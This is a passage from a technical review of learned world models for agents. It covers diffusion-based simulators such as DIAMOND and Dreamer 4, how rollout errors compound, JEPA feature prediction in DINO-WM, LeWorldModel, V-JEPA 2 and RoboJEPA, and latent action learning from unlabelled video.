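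But 144 bits is not enough for every game. In Alien, the compressor often erased the player, changed colours and put rewards in the wrong place. With 64 tokens per frame, it redrew the scene properly. The extra tokens also more than doubled the agent's score in Asterix, but they require more computation and memory. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) reduces these requirements by using tokens to describe the change between frames, so they don't have to describe a static background repeatedly.

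### Frames from noise

The third family uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, built an Atari agent called DIAMOND that predicts pixels directly and has no separate compressor. During training, the program adds random noise to the real next frame, and the network learns to recover the clean one:

L = ‖ D(noisy oₜ₊₁, noise level, past frames, past actions) − oₜ₊₁ ‖²

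To generate a frame, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in a few steps, calling the network each time.

One denoising step may not be enough when the next frame is uncertain, as in the game Boxing, where the agent controls the white boxer and the black boxer moves unpredictably. With a single step, the network drew the black boxer as a blur, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of his possible positions. The white boxer was sharp because his action was part of the input. With several steps, the partly denoised image moves toward one possible outcome, and later steps sharpen it. DIAMOND uses three steps per frame, while IRIS needs 16 calls to its network, one for each token.

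Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same recordings of expert play. In IRIS's rollouts of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back between consecutive frames. Only a few pixels were wrong, but the error matters because the agent is supposed to collect rewards and avoid enemies. DIAMOND's rollouts did not have this fault.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, presented in September 2025, replaces the recurrent state-space model with a transformer and a form of diffusion called flow matching. Let x₀ be pure noise, x₁ the clean data and τ a signal level between 0 (all noise) and 1 (clean). The program mixes the two, and the network f learns the direction from noise to data:

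x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁
L = ‖ f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

If a single number has a clean value of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the direction, or velocity, is 1.2. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is −0.1. A step of size 0.25 adds 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 and gives 0.2, and two more steps of the same size reach 0.8.

The network receives only the mixture, so its best prediction is the average velocity over all clean values that could have produced it. That average changes as the noise clears, so the path bends, and a few large steps can end up in the wrong place. An ordinary diffusion model may need 64 or more small steps, which is too slow for an interactive simulator.

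Shortcut steps address this by giving the network the step size d as an extra input. The smallest steps use the loss above. For a larger step, the network first takes two steps of half the size, with velocities b′ and b″, and then learns to output the average velocity, (b′ + b″)/2. One large step then ends up where the two smaller ones would have. Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame.

Diffusion forcing trains a network on sequences such as video by giving each frame its own random noise level, so a single clip may contain clean, slightly noisy and almost unreadable frames. The network learns to clean each frame using the frames before it, which may themselves be noisy. The trained model can therefore generate a new frame from a history that is clean or slightly noisy.

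### How small errors grow

A rollout needs more than good individual predictions, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose that a model misplaces an object by up to ε pixels at every step, and that the game's dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor c. After n steps, the error can be as large as:

ε(1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.1 and n = 50, the limit is about 1 pixel if c is 0.9, 5 pixels if c is 1, and 116 pixels if c is 1.1. The last limit is greater than the width of the frame, which is 64 pixels.

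Some small prediction errors cause sudden failures. In one of Oh and colleagues' tests, an object was moving right along a corridor, and a version of their network placed it one or two pixels short of its true position. The real object had reached a crossroads, so it turned when the next command was "up". The predicted object was still between two walls, so it kept moving right, and every later frame was wrong.

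The same can happen to facts that the state has to preserve. If a model of the key-and-door game has a 1% chance per step of losing the key from its state, the state still contains the key after 100 steps in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of rollouts. In the rest, the model may correctly apply the rule that the door stays shut without a key, and so wrongly predict that the door won't open.

Errors can also compound. In one-step training the model receives real frames, but in a rollout it receives its own slightly faulty predictions, which gradually become less like the training data. Oh and colleagues therefore continued training on chains of three and then five predictions. Another precaution is to keep rollouts short. DreamerV3 trains its agent on 16-step rollouts, and IRIS uses 20 steps.

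Dreamer 4 has two remedies of its own. The first is to train the network to predict the clean data x₁ instead of the velocity x₁ − x₀. The velocity contains the random noise x₀, so a network trained to output it has to produce fine, noise-like patterns, and Hafner and colleagues suggest that small errors in these patterns accumulate from frame to frame. Most of Dreamer 4's training loss also measures the error in x₁ rather than in the velocity.

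The table shows the first changes to a basic model, each added to the ones before. The last column is the Fréchet video distance, which measures how much generated clips differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

| Version | Frames per second | Video distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| With shortcut steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network outputs clean data | 9.1 | 326 |
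| Loss also measured on clean data | 9.1 | 151 |
| More weight on less noisy examples | 9.1 | 102 |

Changing the output alone made almost no difference. The large gain came from measuring the loss on clean data as well. The finished model, which had further architectural changes, scored 57, compared with 124 for the same architecture using velocities throughout. The researchers cut the 20-second videos into 16-frame pieces for scoring, so the score shows whether the picture decays over a long rollout but is weak evidence of whether events follow the rules of the game.

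The DIAMOND paper had reached a similar conclusion by comparing two versions of a model trained on the same recordings of Breakout. One version learned to output the noise in a picture. When the input is almost all noise, such a network can do well by copying its input, so its first denoising step is poor. With ten or fewer denoising steps per frame, its rollouts quickly degraded. The other version learned to output something close to the clean picture when the noise was strong, and its rollouts stayed much more stable over 1,000 frames, even with one step per frame.

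Dreamer 4's second remedy is to add a little noise to the past frames before predicting the next one. Diffusion forcing has already trained the network to work from noisy histories, so it can treat small errors in its own earlier frames as noise. Hafner and colleagues do not test this remedy separately in their comparison, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

### Sixteen tasks inside a model of Minecraft

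Dreamer 4's main test was Minecraft, a game in which players explore a randomly generated world, dig up materials and build things from blocks. The model has 2 billion parameters and trained on 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the mouse and keyboard actions. Its compressor reduces each frame from 691,200 numbers to 8,192, a factor of 84, compared with a factor of 384 for Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor.

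Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Minecraft's mechanics by having a person play inside it. The player received a starting frame and one of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, or looking away from an object and back. The model then generated every later frame in response to the player's mouse and keyboard input. The player attempted the same tasks in earlier Minecraft models.

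| Model | Context | Frames per second on one GPU | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 seconds | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 1.6 seconds | 20 | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | 1.6 seconds | about 5 (estimated) | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 21 | 14 of 16 |

The large Oasis model could handle placing torches and opening a door, but it failed at building. After the player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that nobody had built, whereas Dreamer 4 showed the blocks where the player put them. Oasis's failure resembles the problem with action-free video, because the model continued the scene as a typical recording might instead of showing the result of the player's actions.

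A gap of 14 to 5 is large, even though Dreamer 4's developers chose the tasks. The test is also more informative about planning than a video-quality score, because it checks whether particular actions had the right results. However, the tasks used Minecraft's ordinary rules, which the training videos showed at length, so success shows that Dreamer 4 can accurately simulate a familiar game. Even in that game, it keeps only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or changed. Its rollouts were still good enough to train an agent that occasionally found diamonds in the real game.

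### Unfamiliar objects, levels and rules

These designs work best on new layouts made from familiar parts, and less well on new kinds of object. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller drove on tracks that the game had just generated, using a compressor and predictor trained on other tracks.

Suppose somebody adds a green key to the key-and-door game, whose training frames contained only yellow and blue keys. A compressor like IRIS's must encode the new frame with its existing 512 tokens, and its decoder has only learned to draw scenes from the old game. The green key might come out as a blue key or as bare floor. In the second case, the predictor receives no information about the key, and planning cannot recover it. Dreamer's compressors may fail in the same way, because training never rewarded them for preserving a green key.

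Compressors can lose small objects, even familiar ones, because leaving them out barely affects the reconstruction loss. Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls, which was irrelevant to the task, but not the tiles on the racing track, which the agent needed to earn points.

DIAMOND's Atari version avoids this problem because the green key's pixels go straight into the network. But the network still has no training examples of what a green key does. Alonso and colleagues saw how their model fills such gaps when they trained a larger version on 87 hours of play from one map of the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Players rarely press "jump" in mid-air, where it has no effect, so the training data contained few examples of that rule. The model generalized from ordinary jumps and let players jump again in the air. Rollouts were also more likely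 to go wrong in parts of the map that players seldom visited.

New levels of the same game can cause similar trouble. IRIS struggled to simulate the later levels of Frostbite. To reach them, the player must build an igloo and then walk back to it. The agent seldom managed this, so the model had almost no frames from beyond the first level. Krull has more varied levels, but IRIS simulated them well, probably because the agent moved between them often. Whether the training data covered a level mattered more than how different the level looked.

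Hafner and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training a version of Dreamer 4 only on videos of the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests, deserts and oceans. When they gave it starting frames from the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, it generated poor video. They don't quantify this or say whether the compressor or the predictor caused it. Adding Nether videos without action labels to the training data recovered much of the lost quality, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of visual data from the Nether.

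Hidden rule changes are a problem for the predictor. A recurrent state could in principle record that the yellow key has just failed to open the door, and the model could use this in later predictions. But if the yellow key worked in every training game, the model can store that rule permanently in its weights, and training does not reward it for tracking whether the rule still holds.

Researchers have mostly avoided these problems by training a new model for each environment. Emulator-based planners could switch Atari games by loading a different ROM file. DIAMOND has to be retrained for each game, which takes another 100,000 actions of experience (about two hours of play) and 2.9 days on one graphics card. DreamerV3 uses the same settings across tasks but learns new weights for each one.

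PlaNet was a partial exception. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a single agent on all six of their control tasks without indicating which task it was facing. It solved all six, though it learned more slowly than agents trained on one task each. One model can therefore cover several environments, but all six were in its training data.

Training the compressor to predict rewards might help it keep small objects that matter, such as the tiles on the racing track. But Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out that a compressor specialised for one task may need retraining for the next.

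## Predicting learned features instead of pixels

A pixel loss weights every pixel equally, so a model may learn the brick pattern on a wall but miss the object that determines the game's outcome. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder turns each frame into a set of numbers called features, and a predictor estimates the features of a later frame instead of its pixels. The features are a latent state, like Dreamer's, but the model isn't trained to reconstruct the frame from them.

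LeCun argues that much of any real scene is unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the example of a field, where a model can learn to predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of every blade of grass. A pixel loss still penalises errors in the grass, so the model uses capacity on it, whereas an encoder can leave the grass out of its features. *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) adds that pixel prediction takes a lot of compute, citing the 22 million GPU-hours used to train Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia.

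### A loss with a trivial solution

The simplest version has an encoder, a predictor and one loss:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)
ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)
L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The target zₜ₊₁ comes from the same encoder that is being trained, so training can lower the loss by improving the predictions or by making the targets easier to predict. The easiest target is a constant. If the encoder and the predictor both output zeros for every frame of the key-and-door game, the loss is 0, the lowest possible value, but the features contain nothing about the agent, the keys or the door. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the encoder can drop only the facts that are hard to predict.

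DreamerV3's training similarly favors a simpler state, but its reconstruction loss counteracts this because different frames can't be reconstructed from a constant state. A JEPA has no reconstruction loss, so it needs another safeguard, and three are common.

The first is a frozen encoder. Researchers train the encoder on another task, then fix its weights and train only the predictor. The targets can't collapse because they stay fixed during training, but the model is limited to what the encoder already captures.

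The second is a slowly updated target. V-JEPA 2 trains its encoder this way, using a second copy of the encoder to compute the targets. If θ denotes the encoder's weights and θ̄ the copy's, each training step sets:

θ̄ ← 0.99925 θ̄ + 0.00075 θ

Training also treats the target as fixed (the stop-gradient operation in DreamerV3), so it can't directly pull the target towards the prediction. A constant encoding would still have zero loss, but training tends not to reach it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that this procedure has weak theoretical support, since it doesn't generally minimise any well-defined objective.

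Their own model, LeWorldModel, uses the third safeguard, a penalty called SIGReg that makes collapse costly:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

Z is the collection of features from a batch of frames. SIGReg measures how far their distribution is from a standard bell curve in every direction. Testing this directly is difficult with 192 dimensions, so the program projects the features onto 1,024 random directions. Each direction gives an ordinary list of numbers h₁, …, h_N, which the program scores with:

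T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt, where φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ e^(i t hₙ)

The function φ determines the whole distribution of the list, e^(−t²/2) is the corresponding function for a bell curve, and w is a weighting. SIGReg is the average of T over all the directions. If every feature has collapsed to zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere, and at t = 2 the gap between the two functions is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The gap is close to zero when the features are spread out like a bell curve.

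SIGReg makes the features vary, but it doesn't ensure that they vary with the things a task depends on.

### Planning towards a picture

Most of these models don't predict rewards. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into goal features z_g. The cost of a plan with H actions is the distance between its predicted result and the goal, such as ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². To find a plan with a low cost, the systems below use the cross-entropy method:

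1. Sample many action sequences at random, drawing each action from a bell curve.
2. Use the model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. Score each result by its distance from the goal features.
4. Keep the best few sequences and fit new bell curves to them.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new curves, usually 10 to 30 times.
6. Carry out the first action or the first few, take a new frame, and plan again.

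Suppose a plan has only one action, the predicted feature equals the action, and the goal is 0.7. The first six samples are −1.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. The two closest to the goal are 0.4 and 0.9, so the next bell curve has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and most of the new samples will be near the goal. In its largest searches, LeWorldModel samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and predicts five steps for each sequence. That is 45,000 predictions per plan, so the speed of a single prediction matters a great deal.

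Distance to a goal picture is a cruder guide than the values in the Bellman equation. In the key-and-door game, the picture would show the agent on the goal square, which is 20 moves away by way of the key. A planner that looks 20 moves ahead can find that route, but one that looks only five moves ahead may walk up to the locked door and stay there, because no other five-move plan ends closer to the picture. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) addresses this problem. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the method shapes the features so that distances between them approximate values. *H-JEPA* (2026) instead stacks several models so that the higher ones predict over longer intervals.

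### DINO-WM on new layouts and shapes

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined this kind of planning with a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, which Meta had trained on about 142 million images. DINOv2 divides a frame into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each environment, using recordings that included actions.

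In Push-T, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into the position shown in the goal picture. DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 32% for IRIS and 30% for DreamerV3. All three learned from the same recordings without rewards, a setting that DreamerV3 was not designed for. In two simpler navigation tasks, DreamerV3 did slightly better than DINO-WM. When DINO-WM used DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image instead of the spatial grid, its success on Push-T fell to 44%.

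Three further tests changed the environment.

| Change at test time | DINO-WM | DreamerV3 | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall and door in new positions (success) | 82% | 76% | 6% |
| Two unseen block shapes (success) | 34% | 18% | 14% |
| Fewer than half as many particles to gather (distance from target shape, lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.53 | 0.86 |

The models in the first test had trained on many positions of the wall and door. DreamerV3 performed nearly as well as DINO-WM, so the variety of training layouts probably contributed more than the choice of features. The unseen shapes were much harder. Training included only four shapes, which Zhou and colleagues consider too few to infer the relevant physical parameters. The encoder can represent a plus-shaped block, but the predictor has to predict how the block turns when the agent pushes one of its arms.

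The same division applies to the green key in the key-and-door game. DINOv2's features would probably distinguish it from a blue key, because the encoder has trained on far more than one game, but the predictor would still have no examples of what the green key does.

### Pretraining the predictor on web video

DINO-WM trained its predictor from scratch in every environment. Baldassarre and colleagues instead trained a predictor on about 66 million web videos without action labels, also using DINOv2 features. They then added small layers for the actions and continued training on recordings from three of the DINO-WM environments.

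| Training of the predictor | Push-T | Two rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 46.9% | 87.1% | 59.4% |
| Pretrained, only the action layers trained further | 49.4% | 91.1% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained, all layers trained further | 59.4% | 93.8% | 68.7% |

With 512 trials per environment, the gains from full fine-tuning are probably real. Web video therefore helped even in simple simulations that look nothing like it, and Baldassarre and colleagues expect a larger benefit in more realistic settings. The model still needed action-labeled recordings from each environment, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

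### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together from the pixels of one environment, using SIGReg to prevent collapse. It has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours, and compresses each frame to 192 numbers. On Push-T it succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. PLDM is an earlier JEPA that also learns its own encoder but needs seven loss terms. LeWorldModel made a complete plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

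DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. LeWorldModel did worst in the simplest environment, two rooms joined by a door. Maes and colleagues suggest that this environment has too little variety for the learned features to match a bell curve with many dimensions. In all these tests, the start and goal came from the same recording, so the results are weak evidence about new environments. A new environment would normally require another training run.

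In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting features does not by itself ensure that a model keeps the information needed for control. They added two training signals. One trains the model to produce features from which the action between consecutive observations can be inferred, and the other aligns the features with the physical positions and motion of the scene. Their model succeeded in 100% of trials in the two rooms, 98% on Push-T and 87% with the cube. However, the second signal requires physical measurements, so this version does not learn from video alone.

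### V-JEPA 2 in two unfamiliar laboratories

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of feature prediction on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on 1 million images and more than 1 million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This stage used no action data.

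They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of Franka robot arms controlled by people. The encoder had been trained on about 16,000 times as much internet video. The robot recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position (three numbers), orientation (three) and opening (one). The training loss covered one-step predictions and two-step rollouts.

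The tests used Franka arms in two laboratories that are not in Droid, each with a single uncalibrated camera. The model's weights were the same in both. For each action, the planner ran ten rounds of the cross-entropy method with 800 samples per round, looking only one step ahead. Pick-and-place required three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched between them on a fixed schedule.

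Assran and colleagues compared the model with two others, Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a policy that chooses actions directly. It had been trained on more than 1 million robot recordings, and they trained it further on all of Droid. They also trained Cosmos on Droid and planned with it in the same way, but tested it only in the second laboratory. They ran ten trials per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
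|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

These are good results for a model with no training data from either room. They show transfer to new surroundings and objects, but the type of arm and the physical rules stayed the same. The samples are small, and the model succeeded more often at picking and placing a cup (80%) than at grasping one (65%), even though the longer task includes a grasp.

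The model was also sensitive to the camera's position. A command such as "move 5 cm to the left" produces different motion in the image depending on where the camera is. V-JEPA 2-AC does not receive the camera's position, so it has to infer the direction from the image, which often doesn't show the robot's base. Assran and colleagues moved the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees from the robot's base, and recorded 200 random arm movements at each position. They compared each real movement with the one the model inferred from the frames before and after it. The inferred directions were rotated from the real ones by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. On movements of about 5 cm, the average error was about 1.6 cm.

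A robot could correct this by making random movements, estimating the rotation and applying the reverse to its commands. Assran and colleagues instead tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well. They call the results zero-shot, which is accurate for the weights, but choosing the camera position by experiment was a small amount of adaptation.

### RoboJEPA

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) presented a larger successor. It trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 types of robot. The datasets contain 15,022 hours of video showing 6,692 hours of robot activity, some of it filmed by several cameras. The frozen encoder is V-JEPA 2.1, because predictors using the original V-JEPA 2 features did not improve reliably with scale.

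Prediction error on held-out recordings followed a formula:

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the amount of training computation, and E is an error that more computation can't remove. The researchers estimated A, α, γ and E from their results. Models with lower prediction errors also planned better. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters and more than 10²² operations of training solved object tasks where the best first move doesn't bring the scene closer to the goal picture. V-JEPA 2-AC needed several goal pictures for pick-and-place because of this problem, but RoboJEPA plans from one.

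On a real Franka arm, success at grasping, lifting and pick-and-place rose with model size. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Larger models therefore seem to do better on longer plans. A new type of robot would probably still require training, because the model has separate input layers for each type it was trained on.

### Are features better than pixels?

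One objection to LeCun's argument is that an encoder discards details before anyone knows which ones a later task will need. LeWorldModel provides some evidence for this. When Maes and colleagues turned its predictions for the robot arm back into pictures, the cube was in the right place but the angle of the gripper was often wrong. They also trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from the features. For the gripper's rotation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.21 with the true values, compared with 0.92 for estimates from DINO-WM's features.

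In another test, they changed an object's colour partway through a recording. The model's prediction error did not rise significantly, though it rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place. Ignoring colour is useful if somebody repaints the walls, but it could leave a model unable to distinguish two keys that differ only in colour. Predicting pixels doesn't guarantee that a model keeps such details either. Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor, for example, lost the tiles on the racing track.

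Pixel predictions are also easier to inspect. Anyone watching a rollout from Oasis can notice that it has added a building. To inspect a JEPA's predictions, researchers have to train a separate decoder that turns features into pictures. Assran and colleagues did this and found that V-JEPA 2-AC placed a cup slightly too low by the end of a rollout. The backgrounds in the decoded pictures were blurry, which they attribute partly to the decoder, so a flaw in a picture may come from the decoder rather than the prediction.

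The cleanest comparisons add a pixel loss to an otherwise unchanged model. On Push-T, this lowered DINO-WM's success rate from 92% to 80% and LeWorldModel's from 96% to 86%. Maes and colleagues suggest that the extra loss makes the model encode visual details that don't matter for control. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study with a similar finding, that training a video model to predict rather than to reconstruct makes its latent states informative about actions. Still, both Push-T results come from a single task in a familiar environment.

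Comparisons between complete systems are harder to interpret. V-JEPA 2-AC beat Cosmos on most of the robot tasks, but its planner also evaluated ten times as many samples per round. Even so, it took 16 seconds per action, while Cosmos took four minutes. This is strong evidence that feature prediction makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that its predictions are better. V-JEPA 2-AC is probably faster because its predictor is much smaller (300 million parameters against 7 billion) and needs one pass per prediction instead of repeated denoising. The speed doesn't come from a smaller state, since V-JEPA 2-AC represents each frame with 360,448 numbers and the frame itself has only 196,608.

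Baldassarre and colleagues compared their model, DINO-world, with Cosmos on predicting video. In one test, the models predicted which objects would be where half a second later. On a varied set of videos, DINO-world scored 47.0, the largest Cosmos model scored 40.7, and copying the last frame scored 42.1. The test favours DINO-world, because it converts Cosmos's frames into DINOv2 features before scoring them. The models were also tested on telling physically possible videos from impossible ones. Cosmos scored higher than DINO-world on one benchmark (99.5% to 91.3%) and lower on two (60.1% to 76.0%, and 44.8% to 63.7%). LeCun is a co-author of all the papers behind these direct comparisons, so results from groups without a stake in the design would be valuable.

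Predicting features doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty, because an encoder that leaves out irrelevant details such as grass must still represent uncertain events that matter to the task, such as whether a door will open. Like most of these models, DINO-world makes a single prediction, which tends towards an average when several futures are possible. Its predicted features became blurrier further ahead, and its forecasts of street scenes were inaccurate by about one second ahead. *VJEPA* instead predicts a probability distribution over future features, though *From Generation to Simulation* notes that the evidence for this approach is limited to theory and toy experiments.

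## Learning what actions do from video without action labels

V-JEPA 2's encoder could train on ordinary internet video, but its predictor needed far scarcer recordings that included a robot's actions. Latent action learning tries to get around this shortage by having a network infer a code, called a latent action, from consecutive frames. This code stands in for the unrecorded action.

### Two networks and a narrow code

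Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced a version called LAPO (Latent Action Policies). It trains two networks together:

1. The inverse model receives the frames before and after an action and outputs a code: zₜ = g(oₜ, oₜ₊₁).
2. The forward model receives only the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame: ôₜ₊₁ = f(oₜ, zₜ).
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, ‖ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖².

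Both networks also receive one frame from further back. With no limit on the code, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into it and the forward model could output the copy. LAPO therefore replaces each code with the nearest entry in a small learned vocabulary, much as IRIS does with patches of an image. The forward model already has the earlier frame, so the best use of a small code is to record what changed. In a game without randomness, the button the player pressed is a very compact description of that change.

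Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained a separate model for each game on about 8 million frames of expert play, without action labels. In many games, the codes LAPO inferred for the actions formed clusters that closely matched the real buttons. They then trained a policy to imitate the expert's codes. A small decoder, trained on fewer than 256 labelled transitions, turned the codes into button presses. The resulting policy played as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for 4 million steps.

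*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to internet video. The model, the first in a Google DeepMind series, has 11 billion parameters and trained on 30,000 hours of video from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games. It has only eight codes, so choosing one takes three bits, compared with 345,600 bits for a frame of 160 by 90 pixels.

To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, and Genie generates the next frame. At first the player doesn't know what each number does, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each number had the same effect across different starting images, including sketches and photographs. The model ran at about one frame per second and had a memory of 16 frames.

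To measure control, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard score for how closely one image matches another:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

M is the largest possible pixel value. Genie generated each clip twice, once with codes inferred from the real video and once with random codes, and both versions were compared with the real frames. In a 2.5-billion-parameter version of Genie, the inferred codes scored 1.91 points higher after four frames, which means the squared error was about 1.6 times as large with random codes. The codes clearly affected the picture, but a code that controlled something other than actions, such as the movement of clouds, would also raise the score.

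Better evidence comes from a test in CoinRun, a Procgen platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training video. Bruce and colleagues inferred codes for expert play, trained a policy to imitate them, and used 200 labelled examples to map the codes to buttons. The policy solved as many levels as one trained on the true actions. The mapping did not use the current frame, so the codes must have had nearly the same meaning throughout the game.

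### Which code is "left"?

Suppose a corridor game has two buttons, left and right, and the model has two codes, 0 and 1. One solution uses 0 for left and 1 for right. Another does the reverse. Both reproduce every video perfectly, so the loss can't favour either. In general, for any reshuffling σ of the codes, the networks

g′(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = σ(g(oₜ, oₜ₊₁)) and f′(oₜ, z) = f(oₜ, σ⁻¹(z))

have exactly the same loss as g and f. Eight codes allow 8! = 40,320 such reshufflings. In the corridor, a single labelled press of "left" settles the matter.

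That assumes the codes keep the same meaning everywhere, which the loss does not require. The model could use 0 for left in a grey room and 1 for left in a blue one. With 20 differently coloured rooms, there are about a million (2²⁰) equally good solutions, and a label from one room can't establish what a code means in the next. A small vocabulary encourages the networks to reuse codes but doesn't guarantee it. In the Procgen game BigFish, LAPO produced four clusters for each button. Schmidt and Jiang also found that extra labels stopped helping their decoder at some point, probably because it received the code without the frame. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves that a modified LAPO objective recovers suitable codes under certain conditions.

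A second ambiguity is what the code records. Suppose a car drives left or right at random outside a window in the corridor. The agent covers 16 bright pixels and the car 100, on a dark background. Without a code, the forward model's best prediction shows each object at half brightness in both possible positions, with a loss of 0.25 per pixel.

| What the one-bit code records | Error from the agent | Error from the car | Total |
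|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| The agent's direction | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The car's direction | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Training will produce codes that represent the car's movement, so choosing a code will control the car. Four codes would be enough for both objects, but each button would then correspond to two codes, and a planner choosing a code would also be choosing what the car does.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version of the method and connected it to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. According to *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), their analysis shows that the codes may favour outside noise over the action when the noise varies more. This is consistent with experiments in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of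 Distractors* (2025), where LAPO struggled on simulated control tasks with distracting motion, and simpler methods worked better. Using some true action labels while learning the codes, rather than only afterwards, improved the results significantly. *LAFP* (2026) reports that several studies found that labelling around 10% of the data significantly improved later imitation learning.

Filming a scene from several viewpoints may also help separate camera motion from changes in the scene, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). The survey also warns that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of control, as the car example illustrates. Recent systems still use some labels. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), for example, improves a policy within the space of codes but uses a small labelled set to turn those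 codes into physical actions.

Even a perfect code describes the effect of an action, not the command. On a slippery floor, a failed press of "up" looks exactly like "wait", so the inverse model assigns both the same code. Because the code already specifies the result, the forward model can predict it without learning that moves sometimes fail.

The same problem arises at the locked door in the key-and-door game. Pressing "right" without the key leaves the agent where it is, which again looks like "wait". The training video therefore contains no example of the "move right" code at a locked door, and if a planner tries that code there, the model may predict that the agent walks through. To avoid this, the mapping from buttons to codes has to depend on whether the agent has the key, so the mapping ends up containing part of the game's rules.

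This helps when only the controls are new. If "up" now moves the agent left, the forward model can stay the same and only the mapping has to change.

### When the situation gives the action away

Action labels don't solve every problem with recorded gameplay, because players choose actions to suit the situation. Suppose a fork in the road has a sign, and 98% of recorded players turn the way it points. A model that predicts the turn from the sign alone, without using the action labels, will be right 98% of the time. But if a planner uses that model to predict the result of turning the other way, the prediction will be wrong every time.

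This is confounding: the sign influences the action, and the action determines the result, so the sign predicts the result even though it doesn't turn the player. If every player obeyed it, then for every history h and action a in the data,

p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h)

and no amount of such data would distinguish a model that uses the action from one that ignores it. Random actions would, which is one benefit of the 30% random play in Oh and colleagues' Atari recordings. Latent codes have a related weakness. If the forward model can predict a turn from the sign, the code doesn't need to record it, so control may be poorest where people behave most predictably.

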